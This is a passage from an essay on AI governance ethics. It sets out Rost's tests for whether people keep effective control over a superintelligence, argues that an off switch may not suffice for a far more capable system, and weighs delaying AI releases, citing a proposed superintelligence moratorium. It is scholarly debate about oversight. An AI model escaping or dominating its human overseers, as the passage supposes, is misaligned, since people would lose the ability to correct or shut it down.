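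Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, offers tests that could help distinguish these cases. Identifiable human institutions must have both the authority to override or shut down the system and the abilities needed to do so. People must also be able to contest its decisions. By this standard, even a system that always treated people well would dominate them if they had no effective control over it. Rost thinks better institutions alone could not provide that control over a superintelligence permanently far more capable than the people it governed. If he is right, a promise to keep an off switch would not be enough for such a system, because people might be unable to tell when to use it.

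### A release that only slows benefits

A release that only slows benefits is much easier to defend. Suppose the developer has instead promised to make a safe medical system available by 2030, and a legislature lets it wait until 2035 to keep prices down. The delay doesn't risk extinction or permanent rule. People born after 2035 may lose little, and the living can waive their own claims to earlier treatment.

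Even here, a majority who are healthy cannot waive the claims of people who will die in 2032 without the treatment. The legislature may still be justified in allowing the delay, for instance if it needs the money to save more lives elsewhere. But it would have to defend its choice to the patients who lost out, since they did not agree to it.

A delay could also last much longer than anyone intended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades, and acknowledges that this would mean forgoing useful AI and accepting some risk of authoritarian government. Bostrom fears that a worldwide ban might become permanent, because each generation of healthy decision-makers could prefer to leave the risk to the next. This would be less likely if a legislature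 had to review the delay every few years, using the evidence on safety.
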